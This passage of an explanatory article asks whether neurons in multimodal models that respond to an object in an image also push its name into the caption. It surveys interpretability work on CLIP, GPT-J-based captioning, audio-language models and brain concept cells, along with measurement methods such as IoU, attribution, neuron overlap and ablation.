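# Do neurons in multimodal models hold the same concept in images and in captions?

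## What would it mean for a neuron to hold the same concept in an image and a caption?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in an image and produces text about it, such as a caption or the answer to a question. It computes with many small units called neurons. Each neuron produces one number, its activation, for each piece of the input. People can tell what raises the activation of some neurons. For example, a neuron may have a high activation on pictures of horses and a low one on almost everything else. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of trained networks, treat such neurons as clues to what a model has recognised.

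Suppose a model has a neuron of this kind and writes the caption "a horse in a field". The neuron may have contributed very little to the word "horse", with other neurons contributing most. To find out, we need to compare what activates the neuron in the picture with the words it makes more likely in the caption. That requires knowing how a captioning model gets from pixels to words.

### From photograph to caption

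Captioning models commonly have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), a projector converts those vectors into a form that a language model accepts, and the language model writes the caption. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) studies a system that is old and small by current standards but simple enough to follow part by part.

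Given a photograph of a horse, the system scales it to 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into a 14-by-14 grid of 196 patches. The vision encoder, BEiT, produces a vector of 1,024 numbers for each patch. The projector, a single linear layer that is essentially one matrix multiplication, turns each of these into a vector of 4,096 numbers, the size that the language model GPT-J uses for words. GPT-J then receives the 196 vectors where it would normally receive word vectors, followed by the words "A picture of".

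GPT-J then generates the caption by ordinary next-word prediction. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one), adds the most probable token to the caption, and runs again with that token included in its input.

BEiT was trained only on images, GPT-J only on text, and the projector on images paired with captions. Any link between pictures of horses and the word "horse" therefore has to arise in the projector or inside GPT-J, which makes the system well suited to studying that link. Other captioning systems often use an encoder already trained on captions, so part of the link may already exist in the encoder's output.

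Inside GPT-J, every position in the input, whether it holds a patch or a word, has a running vector called the residual stream. Each of the model's 28 layers adds two things to it:

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + \text{attn}_i^{\ell} + \text{ff}_i^{\ell}$$

Here $i$ is the position and $\ell$ is the layer. The attention term brings in information from earlier positions. The feed-forward term, which contains the neurons, works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix to get one score (a logit) per token, then converts the scores into probabilities.

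The image patches that show a horse come before the position where the model predicts the word "horse". A neuron that activates on a horse patch adds its contribution at that patch's position, so it affects the caption only if attention in a later layer moves the information to the caption's positions.

### A neuron detects one thing and writes another

GPT-J has 16,384 neurons in each feed-forward layer, or about 459,000 in all. Neuron $k$ has a vector of input weights $w_k$ and a vector of output weights $v_k$. Leaving out constant bias terms, the layer computes

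$$\text{ff}(h) = \sum_k a_k\, v_k, \qquad a_k = \phi(w_k \cdot h)$$

The product $w_k \cdot h$ is large when the running vector $h$ points in the same direction as the input weights. The function $\phi$ is a fixed curve that lets large positive values through and flattens most negative ones to nearly zero. So the input weights work as a detector, and the activation $a_k$ measures how strongly the neuron has detected its direction. The neuron then writes to the residual stream by adding its output weights $v_k$, scaled by $a_k$. Since $v_k$ is the same for every input, the neuron writes in the same direction no matter what activated it.

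*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the same sum and describes the layer as a kind of retrieval, in which the input produces keys and the layer adds up the values that belong to them. This description comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), which studied language models without vision. It found that the keys correlate with text patterns that people can interpret, which are shallow in the lower layers and more semantic in the upper layers. The values, particularly in the upper layers, favour tokens likely to appear immediately after the pattern. For example, a neuron that detects a phrase about a horse might promote "saddle" or "galloped". So even in a text-only model, we can't assume that a neuron writes the concept it detects.

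Newer language models such as Llama use a slightly different neuron, with a second set of input weights $g_k$ that acts as a gate:

$$a_k = \text{Swish}(g_k \cdot h)\,(w_k \cdot h)$$

Swish is another curve that passes large positive values and mostly flattens negative ones. Since only the first factor goes through it, the activation can be strongly negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its output vector. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compares the input and output weights of neurons in 12 language models with gates of this general kind. Some neurons write back roughly the direction they detect (enrichment), some remove it (depletion), and others write a direction unrelated to anything they detect. Enrichment neurons dominate in the early-middle layers, while later layers tend more towards depletion.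 A horse neuron of the depletion type would activate because "horse" was present in the residual stream, and then reduce it. The comparison shows that real models contain all of these arrangements, but it uses only the weights of text models, so it does not show how often they occur with images.

Researchers can see what a neuron writes by multiplying $v_k$ by the unembedding matrix and reading off the tokens with the highest scores. This treats a vector from the middle of the network as if it meant the same thing at the end, which Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. If the neuron is active at the position where the model is predicting the next word, it adds about $a_k\,(v_k \cdot u_t)$ to the score of token $t$, where $u_t$ is that token's row of the unembedding matrix. This estimate ignores later layers and a normalisation step before the end. To take invented numbers,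 an activation of 5 and a product $v_k \cdot u_{\text{horse}}$ of 0.4 raise the score for "horse" by 2, which multiplies its odds against an unaffected word by about seven. With a product of 0.01, the same activation does almost nothing, so measuring activation alone would not distinguish these two neurons.

### Image response, text response and output effect

"This neuron represents horses" can therefore mean at least three things. The neuron's *image response* is how strongly it activates on images, or regions of images, that show a horse. Its *text response* is how strongly it activates when the model reads words for a horse, for example in a user's question. Its *output effect* is how much it raises or lowers the probability of particular words in the text the model generates. The image and text responses both concern the detector, with different inputs. The output effect also depends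 on the writer and on how later layers use what the neuron writes.

Any two of a neuron's image response, text response and effect on the output can agree while the third does not. For example, a neuron might activate strongly on image patches of a horse and just as strongly when a user types "horse", while its output vector promotes "saddle", "rider" and "stable". This neuron would not make the word "horse" more likely in the caption, and it might make a competing word more likely.

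The neuron could instead have an output vector that favours "horse" and input weights that make it activate on horse patches but not on the typed word. The architecture allows this because the vectors that the projector produces for a horse need not point in the same direction as the vector for the word. This neuron would detect a horse in the image and make the word "horse" more likely in the caption, which is what most people would want from a horse neuron. An experiment that looked for neurons that activate on both pictures and sentences would miss it.

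The remaining case is a neuron carried over from the language model's training on text. It activates on "mare" and "foal" in a sentence and promotes "horse", but barely responds to a photograph of a horse. The model may still output "horse" in the caption because of other neurons.

The question in the title is whether a neuron that activates on the horse in a picture also makes the word "horse" more likely in the caption. This compares the neuron's image response with its output effect. Many studies instead compare image response with text response. They run the model on pictures of a thing and on sentences about it, then look for neurons that are active in both cases. This is a reasonable way to look for shared representations, and it is convenient because both responses are activations that can be recorded in the same way. But these studies use text that the model reads rather than captions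 that it writes.

In captioning, the distinction between responding to a word and producing it is slightly less clear, because the model also takes its own output as input. Once the model has written "horse", that word is part of the input for every later step. If a neuron activates at that word's position, the activation can influence the rest of the sentence, but it cannot have produced "horse", which was already there.

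In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied audio rather than images. They played recordings to three models, for example of an angry voice, and separately gave them sentences such as "The speaker feels angry." For each label, they ranked neurons by how much more active they were on that label than on the others, kept the top ones for audio and for text, and identified the neurons in both groups. The neurons that responded most selectively to audio and to text overlapped more for matching labels than for mismatched labels in all nine combinations of model and task where they could test this statistically.

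Lin and colleagues ran a separate experiment to test whether those neurons affect the answer. While a model processed a recording, they shifted the activations of the shared neurons towards the values typical of a different label. In 42 of 72 cases, this made the model give the new label significantly more often than with random sets of neurons of the same size. The effect was significant in 18 of 24 cases for one of the three models but in only 7 of 24 for another, possibly because that model also receives a written transcript of the speech. So the shared neurons often affect the output, but the overlap alone could not have shown this. The models also chose from multiple-choice answers rather than writing captions in their own words.

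### Single cells in the brain

The search for neurons that respond to one concept in several forms began in neuroscience. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for clinical reasons. The patients looked at pictures of people, animals, objects and landmarks. Of 993 recorded units (a unit is the signal of one cell, or of a few that the recording cannot separate), 132 responded to at least one picture. Of these, 51 were invariant, meaning that they responded to very different pictures of the same thing. Most of the 51 responded to particular people, but five responded to animals, including horses.

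The most famous unit responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and the letters of her name. The team tested written names in 18 of its 21 sessions, and only eight of the 132 responsive units responded selectively to both a person and that person's name. Quian Quiroga, Kraskov and colleagues (2009), in *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain*, added spoken names and found single neurons that responded to the same person in pictures, writing and speech. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes the 2009 paper's description of one such neuron, which fired for pictures of Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name, and to a lesser degree for Whoopi Goldberg. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) used a similar design, with three pictures, a written name and a spoken name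 for each person, and reported that the firing of these neurons did not distinguish between pictures of the same person.

All of these findings concern what the cells respond to. In the 2005 experiment, the patients only had to press a key to show whether the picture contained a human face. They did not name anyone, so we cannot tell from the recordings whether the Halle Berry cell helps a person to say "Halle Berry". AI researchers kept this emphasis on the input when they borrowed the idea of a multimodal neuron.

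### The neurons in CLIP

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to artificial networks. The team examined CLIP, an OpenAI system with one network for images and one for text, trained together so that an image and its caption receive matching representations. In the image network they found a "Spider-Man" neuron that responds to spiders, photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him, and an image of the word "spider". A "yellow" neuron responds to the colour and also to images of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". To study a Donald Trump neuron more closely, the team labelled about 650 images by hand. Over 90% of the images with activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump.

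This discovery was striking in 2021 because the older vision models that researchers had examined contained detectors for faces or dogs but nothing this abstract. It could not answer the question about captions, though. CLIP scores how well an image and a piece of text match, but it does not write text. When it is used as a classifier, a person supplies the candidate labels and CLIP ranks them. A CLIP neuron therefore cannot raise the probability of a next word, so it has no output effect in the sense used here.

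*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* studies the image side of CLIP, and it uses "responding to text" to mean that the model "reads" text in images. The Spider-Man neuron received the word "spider" as a picture of the written word, through the same pixel input as a photograph of a spider. Typed text goes into CLIP's other network, which has its own neurons, so the Spider-Man neuron never receives it and has no response to it.

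Words in a picture could change CLIP's output. When Goh and colleagues laid the word "iPod" eight times over a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP gave the label "iPod" a probability of 95.5%. However, CLIP was choosing among supplied labels rather than writing a caption. The researchers also looked at an early alternative version of CLIP trained to predict text word by word, which is much closer to captioning, and remarked that its features seemed "pretty similar". That remark doesn't establish how the neurons affect the words the model produces.

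Later researchers kept the term "multimodal neuron" but changed what it requires, so two papers can both report multimodal neurons and have measured different things. Goh and colleagues used the term for neurons that respond to a subject in photographs, drawings and images of its name. Schwettmann and colleagues look in GPT-J for neurons that turn visual input into related words in the caption, so they require a neuron to affect the output. Lin and colleagues, who use the term "cross-modal concept neurons", select neurons by their responses to audio and text, then test their effect on the output.

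### Neurons with several meanings

The imagined horse neuron had only one concept, but many real neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The Spider-Man neuron's breadth is different, because spiders, costumes and comics are all related. In a sample of 50 neurons from a late layer of CLIP's image network, Goh and colleagues judged 76% interpretable and 18% polysemantic, and could not interpret the remaining 6%. Similarly, eight of the 51 invariant units that Quian Quiroga and colleagues found in brain recordings responded to two different people, or to a person and an object. One proposed explanation, which Gerstner and Schütze review, is superposition, in which a network stores its concepts as overlapping directions across many neurons, so a single neuron contributes to several concepts. A concept may also have no neuron of its own. CLIP can often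 recognise that a photograph shows San Francisco, but OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, the company's summary of the CLIP work, reports that the researchers found no "San Francisco" neuron.

Polysemantic neurons are hard to compare across images and captions because each neuron's output vector is fixed. Suppose a neuron activates on both horses and striped awnings, and its output vector favours the word "horse". When the picture shows a horse, the output matches the picture. When it shows a shopfront with a striped awning and no horse, the neuron still pushes the caption towards "horse", and other neurons have to outweigh it. Whether the neuron counts as consistent therefore depends on which pictures the researcher tests. This is one reason some researchers prefer to study sparse autoencoder features, which are directions that a second network extracts from the activations of many neurons at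 once.

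## How is the agreement measured?

Checking a neuron for consistency requires measuring what activates it in images, measuring how it affects the caption, and comparing the two. Most measures cover only one of these steps, and papers combine them differently. Two papers can therefore report different levels of agreement for the same model even if neither contains a mistake.

### Comparing activation maps with object outlines

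A neuron in the language model has one activation for each image patch, so its activations on a photograph form a coarse map. Schwettmann and colleagues arrange a GPT-J neuron's 196 activations in the 14-by-14 grid of the patches, enlarge the grid to the size of the image by interpolation, and keep only the pixels above the 95th percentile. They then compare this mask with the object's outline in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have traced the objects and written captions. The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU):

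$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap O|}{|M \cup O|}$$

Here $M$ is the set of pixels in the neuron's mask and $O$ is the set of pixels inside the outline. If the mask covers 2,500 pixels, the outlined horse covers 4,000 and they share 2,000, the IoU is 2,000/4,500, or about 0.44, where 1 is a perfect match.

The threshold limits how high the score can go. A mask that covers 5% of an image cannot score above 0.1 against a horse that fills half of it, even if every pixel of the mask lies on the horse. The useful figure is therefore how much a neuron's score differs from other neurons' scores. Across 12 COCO categories, the neurons that Schwettmann and colleagues selected matched the outlines better than random neurons from the same layers. Single neurons often match only part of the object. In one photograph, the neuron that the team presents as a horse detector scored 0.36, and five other top neurons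 scored between 0.32 and 0.53. The average of the top neurons' maps scored 0.68.

A neuron that activates on any large animal would outline horses just as well as one specific to horses, so a good IoU on horse photographs does not show that a neuron is specific to them. Schwettmann and colleagues therefore also tested the neurons on ten classes of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and found that the neurons selected for a class were more active on images of that class than on images of the others. The method also requires image vectors that correspond to places in the image. In *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023) could map neuron activations onto the image for the vision-language model LLaVA but not for InstructBLIP, which passes only 32 image vectors to its language model.

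The same ratio works with whole images instead of pixels. Let $A$ be the images that strongly activate a neuron and $C$ the images that show the concept. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compare IoU with 17 other ways of scoring how well a concept describes a neuron, including these:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|C|}$$

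The names may look reversed because the team treats the concept as a prediction of when the neuron will be active. Researchers measure recall when they show people a neuron's top images and ask whether the images fit a description. This very common procedure has a serious flaw, which is that it doesn't penalize descriptions that are too broad. For example, a neuron might activate on only the dogs and the cat in a set of pictures showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The descriptions "pet" and "animal" both have a recall of 1, because they both fit every picture that activates the neuron. The IoU is 1 for "pet" but 0.5 for "animal", because "animal" also fits the three pictures that don't activate the neuron.

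Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests on real neurons. When they doubled the number of images labelled with the correct concept by adding random ones, a reliable score should have fallen. Recall fell for none of the neurons and IoU for 99.8% of them. When they removed half of the correct labels, precision fell for only 46% of neurons and IoU for 94%. So IoU passes both tests, but it reduces each activation to "high" or "not high" and loses the rest of the information. Pearson correlation keeps it:

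$$r = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation on image $i$, $c_i$ indicates whether the image shows the concept, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations. On neurons whose correct concept the team knew in advance, correlation was better than IoU at ranking correct descriptions above wrong ones, averaging 0.88 out of 1 against 0.81 for IoU.

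Even a perfect correlation between a neuron's activation and horse pictures would not show what effect the neuron has on the caption. Work on text-only language models has found that what activates a feature can differ from what the feature does to the output. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a feature that makes a model output words about reputation but has no simple interpretation in terms of inputs. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports that descriptions written from activating inputs fail to capture a feature's effect on the output, and that combining them with output-based descriptions works best.

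### Reading a neuron's words from its weights

The cheapest measure of output effect is the list of tokens that a neuron's output vector favours, usually the top ten:

$$T_k = \text{the ten tokens } t \text{ with the largest } v_k \cdot u_t$$

For the horse detector mentioned above, unit 2019 in layer 14 of GPT-J, the list includes "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden".

The list is the same for every image, so it does not show whether the neuron is active on a given image. It also does not show how strongly the neuron promotes these words, because every neuron has ten top tokens, even if its largest product is close to zero.

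Many of the token lists make no sense. Schwettmann and colleagues count a neuron as interpretable if at least seven of the ten tokens in its list are English words of three letters or more, and only half of the neurons that contributed most to a caption meet this standard. The others may matter just as much to the caption, because they could work through later layers in ways this shortcut cannot decode. Restricting an analysis to interpretable neurons therefore probably makes agreement look more common than it is.

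### Scoring a neuron's contribution to one word

To find out what a neuron did in a particular caption, we need a score that includes its activation. Schwettmann and colleagues use a gradient:

$$g_{k,c} = Z_k^p\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial Z_k^p}$$

Here $y_c$ is the logit of the word $c$ that the model is about to write, and $Z_k^p$ is neuron $k$'s value at image patch $p$, just before the activation function. The derivative measures how much the logit would change if that value rose slightly. Multiplying the derivative by the value estimates how much the logit would drop if the neuron were ablated by setting that value to zero.

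The gradient runs back through every later layer, including attention. A neuron that is active on a horse patch therefore gets credit if attention later carries its information to the position where the model writes "horse". One backward pass scores all the neurons at once, whereas ablating them one by one would take hundreds of thousands of runs.

Schwettmann and colleagues call the estimate a "rough heuristic". It assumes that the logit changes linearly with the neuron's value. Suppose the logit instead rises with the value up to 2 and then levels off. At a value of 5 the gradient is zero, so the score is zero, even though ablating the neuron would remove everything it had added to the logit.

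The team calculates the score for the first noun in the caption, because that noun comes soon after the image and depends less on earlier words. Each neuron gets a separate score for each patch, so the top 20 scores can come from far fewer than 20 neurons. In one image, five of the top 20 scores belong to a single neuron whose top words concern houses and apartments.

Pan and colleagues take a different route. Because the residual stream is a sum, the logit of token $t$ splits into separate terms if we leave out the final normalisation step:

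$$y_t = u_t \cdot h^0 + \sum_{\ell} u_t \cdot \text{attn}^{\ell} + \sum_{\ell}\sum_{k} a_k^{\ell}\,(v_k^{\ell} \cdot u_t)$$

The first term comes from the embedding of the last input token and the second from attention. The third has one entry per neuron, and Pan and colleagues use that entry as the neuron's score:

$$s_{k,t} = a_k\,(v_k \cdot u_t)$$

The direct contribution score leaves out the other two terms and counts only what the neuron adds to the final sum, so it doesn't assume that later layers are linear. But it uses the activation $a_k$ at the last position, where the model is predicting the next word. A neuron that is active only on the horse patches therefore scores zero, however much the caption depends on it. The credit goes instead to attention, or to a later neuron that receives attention's output. And a neuron with a high score may have been activated by the words "a man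 riding a" rather than by the picture.

The gradient and direct-contribution scores select quite different neurons. Schwettmann and colleagues, using gradients, found most of their top neurons in layers 5 to 10 of GPT-J's 28, while Pan and colleagues, using direct contribution, found theirs mainly in the higher layers of LLaVA and InstructBLIP. Those models differ, but Pan and colleagues also ran both methods on the same captions. For the word "church" in one LLaVA caption, the top three neurons were in layers 31, 34 and 39 by direct contribution and in layers 9, 20 and 24 by the gradient score. Gradient attribution is closer to the question about pictures because it can trace a neuron's effect from an image patch to the caption. But both methods choose neurons by their effect on the word, so citing that effect as evidence of agreement is circular.

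### Comparing the words with the picture

Once a neuron has a list of words, someone has to judge whether the words fit the image. For thousands of neurons, researchers leave this to other neural networks. CLIPScore uses CLIP:

$$\text{CLIPScore} = w \cdot \max\big(\cos(E_{\text{image}}, E_{\text{text}}),\, 0\big)$$

$E_{\text{image}}$ and $E_{\text{text}}$ are CLIP's vectors for the picture and the words, and $w$ only sets the scale. BERTScore compares the words with captions that people have written. It takes the vector of each token in one text, finds the most similar token vector in the other, and averages these similarities. Doing so in both directions gives a precision $P$ and a recall $R$, which it combines:

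$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Neither CLIPScore nor BERTScore means much alone. On 1,000 COCO images, Schwettmann and colleagues report a CLIPScore of 23.4 for the neurons' words, 21.7 for the words paired with random images, and 23.6 for the model's own captions. By that measure, the neurons' words are almost as good as the captions. But their BERTScore of 0.385 is much closer to the 0.363 for random pairings than to the 0.525 for captions.

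The disagreement arises because a comma-separated list of words does not look like a caption, which is enough to lower its BERTScore. A fairer comparison is with another list. The team also scored five nouns taken from the human descriptions of each image, which reached 27.9 on CLIPScore and 0.447 on BERTScore. The neurons' words score about 27% of the way from the random pairings to these human nouns on CLIPScore, and about 26% on BERTScore. This rough comparison suggests that the neurons' words fit the images better than chance but considerably worse than the human nouns do.

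Related words also raise both scores, so a neuron that promotes "saddle" and "rider" but not "horse" should still score well on a photograph of a horse. The scores measure whether a neuron's words are on the right topic. To test whether the neuron promotes the object's name, a researcher would have to check the rank of "horse" in the neuron's list, or the size of $v_k \cdot u_{\text{horse}}$.

### Counting shared neurons

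Many studies compare sets of neurons instead. They rank every neuron by how strongly it responds to a concept in one form, rank them again for the other form, and count how many appear near the top of both lists. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets, the Jaccard index is the number of shared neurons divided by the number of distinct neurons in both sets together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

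The ranking needs some care, because some neurons have high activations on almost everything and would appear in every list. In their study of audio models, Lin and colleagues handle this by subtracting a baseline:

$$s^m(c) = \mu^m(c) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|-1}\sum_{c' \neq c}\mu^m(c')$$

Here $\mu^m(c)$ is a neuron's mean activation for label $c$ in form $m$ (audio or text), and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of labels. Lin and colleagues prefer counting neurons to comparing whole activation vectors by cosine similarity, because cosine similarity barely separated matching from mismatched labels in their models.

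We can work out how much overlap to expect by chance. If a model has $N$ neurons and each set holds $k$ of them, every neuron in $A$ has a probability of $k/N$ of also being in a random set $B$, so on average the sets share

$$\mathbb{E}\,|A \cap B| = \frac{k^2}{N}$$

GPT-J has 458,752 neurons, so two random sets of 100 neurons share $10{,}000/458{,}752$, or about 0.02, on average. About 98 of every 100 such pairs would share none.

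Suppose the top 100 neurons for pictures of horses and the top 100 for sentences about horses share 20. The two sets together contain 180 distinct neurons, so the Jaccard index is 20/180, or 0.11. The number of shared neurons is about 900 times what chance would give, and any statistical test would reject chance as the explanation. Yet 80 of the 100 image neurons are missing from the text set, so the overlap can be far above chance even when most of the neurons differ. Two sets of equal size that shared half their neurons would have a Jaccard index of 0.33.

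Real results look much like this example. Lin and colleagues found average Jaccard indices between 0.09 and 0.26 for matching labels, which means that the audio and text sets shared very roughly 17% to 42% of their neurons. Random sets of the same size would have scored 0.0001 to 0.0002. The team calculated the probability of each overlap under random selection with the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement:

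$$P(|A \cap B| = m) = \frac{\binom{k}{m}\binom{N-k}{k-m}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

The probability of an overlap at least as large as the observed one was below $10^{-29}$ for every label.

Comparing the overlap with chance makes the agreement look stronger than it is, because even mismatched labels, such as an angry voice and the sentence "The speaker feels happy", overlapped far more than random sets of neurons, with indices between 0.05 and 0.12. For emotions in the model Qwen2.5-Omni, the overlap for matching labels was about 1,800 times chance but only 1.5 times the overlap for mismatched labels. Some of the shared neurons presumably respond to emotion in general, or to any description of a recording, so a claim about one concept needs the mismatched pairs as its baseline. Lin and colleagues test whether matching labels overlap more than mismatched ones by shuffling which text label goes with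 which audio label and recalculating the difference for every possible order. With five labels there are 120 orders, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/120, but with only two labels it is 0.5, which makes the test useless.

Overlap has a realistic maximum as well as a minimum. When Lin and colleagues replaced the emotion words in their sentences with synonyms, such as "furious" for "angry", the new sets of neurons matched the old ones with an index of only about 0.52, although both came from text. Pan and colleagues found that the share of a noun's top 100 neurons that stayed in the top 100 across five images was above 20% in LLaVA and mostly above 40% in InstructBLIP. Since images of the same kind of thing share only some of their top neurons, an image and a sentence can hardly be expected to share all of theirs. An overlap between image and text is therefore easier to interpret next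 to the overlap between two sets of images.

The choice of $k$ also matters, because the fraction of neurons that two random sets share by chance rises in proportion to $k$. In *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models about the same fact in different forms. One form named the subject and had no image, while another showed the subject and referred to it only as, for example, "the person in the image". In InstructBLIP, the neurons that contributed most to the answer in each form had an overlap of 0.018 for the top 50 and 0.022 for the top 1,000. These figures are almost equal, but chance overlap is 20 times higher for the larger sets, so the second is much less remarkable. In Qwen-VL, the overlap was around 0.3.

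Fu and colleagues rank neurons by the direct contribution score, so their overlap shows how many of the same neurons contribute most to the answer after each of two kinds of input. Lin and colleagues rank neurons by activation, so their overlap shows how many of the same neurons respond most strongly to each kind. The two sets of figures therefore can't be compared, even though both papers report an overlap of top neurons. Neither overlap compares a neuron's response to an image with that neuron's effect on the caption.

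### Comparing written explanations

Another approach is to describe a neuron twice, once from the images that activate it and once from the text, and check whether the descriptions agree. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this by inspection. It shows neurons that activate strongly on both image and text tokens, including one that responds to doughnuts in both, and reports that the concepts usually match.

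Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, automate the comparison for sparse autoencoder features. For each feature, they collect the five images and the five pieces of text with the highest average activation. A large vision-language model then writes one explanation from the images, with the inactive patches blacked out, and another from the text, with the active words in brackets. The team converts both explanations into vectors with the text encoders of CLIP and of ALIGN, a similar system, and calls the feature multimodal if

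$$\min\big(\cos_{\text{CLIP}}(e_{\text{image}}, e_{\text{text}}),\ \cos_{\text{ALIGN}}(e_{\text{image}}, e_{\text{text}})\big) > 0.8$$

where $e_{\text{image}}$ and $e_{\text{text}}$ are the two explanations. This works for concepts that no dataset has labelled in advance, and it gives readers something they can check for themselves.

The result depends on much more than the feature. Moving the threshold changes the number of multimodal features considerably, and the method includes no rule for setting it. The explanations are based on five top examples, so a description that is too broad can fit them perfectly, a weakness Oikarinen and colleagues also found in recall. Two broad descriptions are also likely to resemble each other. To improve the explanations, Lanza and colleagues give the explaining model the question and answer along with the masked image, and the image along with the marked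 text. Both explanations can therefore draw on both kinds of evidence, which could make them agree more than the feature's activations do. The text consists of questions and answers that the model reads, so the method compares the feature's response to images with its response to text.

### Changing activations and watching the output

All of these measures leave open whether the model would have written something else without the neuron. Ablation tests this directly. Researchers set the activations of a set of neurons $S$ to zero and record how far the probability of a word falls:

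$$\Delta_t(S) = p(t \mid x) - p(t \mid x,\ a_S = 0)$$

Here $x$ is the image and any text before the word. Schwettmann and colleagues ablate up to 6,400 of GPT-J's neurons, about 1.4% of the total, in order of attribution score. They compare the result with that of ablating the same number of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers.

The random sets used for comparison need to have as many neurons as the selected set, because removing enough neurons breaks any model. They should also be matched by layer, because neurons for a concept tend to cluster in certain layers. In Qwen2.5-Omni, between 48% and 73% of the neurons that Lin and colleagues selected for each emotion were in the last quarter of the layers, where a change may affect the answer more regardless of what the neurons represent. When the team repeated an experiment with random sets matched layer by layer, the selected neurons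 kept almost all of their advantage.

Random neurons are a lenient control because many are close to zero on any one image, so setting them to zero changes little. Neurons chosen for their contribution are active almost by definition. Lin and colleagues add a harder comparison with the neurons that respond most specifically to audio regardless of text. They also check whether the damage is specific to the concept. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on emotions began a lasting decline after they ablated 1,618 emotion neurons, but its accuracy on other tasks did not begin to decline until they had ablated 71,812.

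Without a check of this kind, a fall in the word's probability can be misleading. Pan and colleagues took LLaVA's caption for an image of a tree and added random noise to the output weights of the top five neurons for one noun at a time. When they changed the neurons for "leaves", the model wrote a caption about branches that no longer mentioned leaves. When they changed the neurons for "branches", it produced a meaningless string of letters. The noun disappeared in both cases, but only the first result looks like the loss of a concept.

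A small effect is ambiguous too. If several neurons promote "horse" and any of them would be enough, ablating one changes little, although each does promote the word. Steering, the kind of shift that Lin and colleagues applied to their shared neurons, approaches the problem from the other side:

$$\tilde{a}_S = a_S + \lambda\,(\mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{current}})$$

The means $\mu$ come from text about the target label and about the label of the current recording, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Steering towards "happy" could make Qwen2.5-Omni give that answer for every silent recording, compared with 20% without steering. One of the random sets of neurons raised the figure to 45%, so steering needs random controls as much as ablation does. Steering shows that a set of neurons *can* push the output towards a concept, but not that it does so at the activations that real images produce,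 which ablation tests better.

### What a complete test would need

To test whether a neuron that activates on a horse also makes the model write "horse", researchers would have to combine these measures in a particular way. They would have to choose the neurons from images alone, for instance by how well their activations correlate with the presence of a horse. Using the caption, the neuron's output weights or its response to the typed word would build part of the answer into the selection. They would then need to test the neurons on new images, so that chance patterns in the first set would not affect the result.

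On the new images, the model would write its own captions. Let $S_c$ be the neurons chosen for concept $c$. The researchers could ablate them and measure the average drop in the log probability of a word $w$, at the point where the model was about to write it:

$$D_{c,w} = \operatorname{mean}_x\big[\log p(w \mid x) - \log p(w \mid x,\ a_{S_c}=0)\big]$$

If the horse neurons are consistent, $D_{\text{horse},\text{horse}}$ should be clearly above zero. It should also exceed $D_{\text{horse},\text{dog}}$, the effect of the same neurons on a different word, and $D_{\text{dog},\text{horse}}$, the effect of different neurons on the same word. Photographs with both a horse and a dog give the strictest comparison, because both sets of neurons are likely to be active. Random sets of neurons, matched in number and layer, would show how much of the drop any similar damage would cause. The word list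 should include "horses" and "pony", since a model that switches from "horse" to one of these has not lost the concept. Steering the horse neurons on pictures without a horse would show whether they can introduce the word.

Researchers should also report results for each neuron. A set of 100 neurons can have a large combined effect even if only five of them promote "horse" and the other 95 do nothing. To claim that image neurons *usually* promote the matching word, researchers would have to report what share of them do. Lin and colleagues come close to this design by using held-out recordings, mismatched labels and interventions, but they choose neurons that respond to both text and audio, and their models answer multiple-choice questions.

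## Do neurons that respond to an object in an image push its name into the caption?

In several captioning models, researchers have found neurons that respond to an object in a photograph and also raise the probability of its name, or at least of related words. It is much less clear what share of the neurons that respond to an object do this. In most experiments, researchers start from a word in the caption and look for the neurons that contributed to it, so every neuron they find affects the word more or less by definition.

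### Where the translation happens

Schwettmann and colleagues ran the founding experiment, on the system that joins BEiT to GPT-J. They compare giving images to a text-only model with a case William Molyneux raised in 1688, when he asked John Locke whether a person born blind who gained sight would recognise by eye the objects they knew by touch. Both networks stayed frozen (their weights did not change) while the projector learned to connect them. The team first asked whether the projector turns the image into words by itself or whether GPT-J has to do it.

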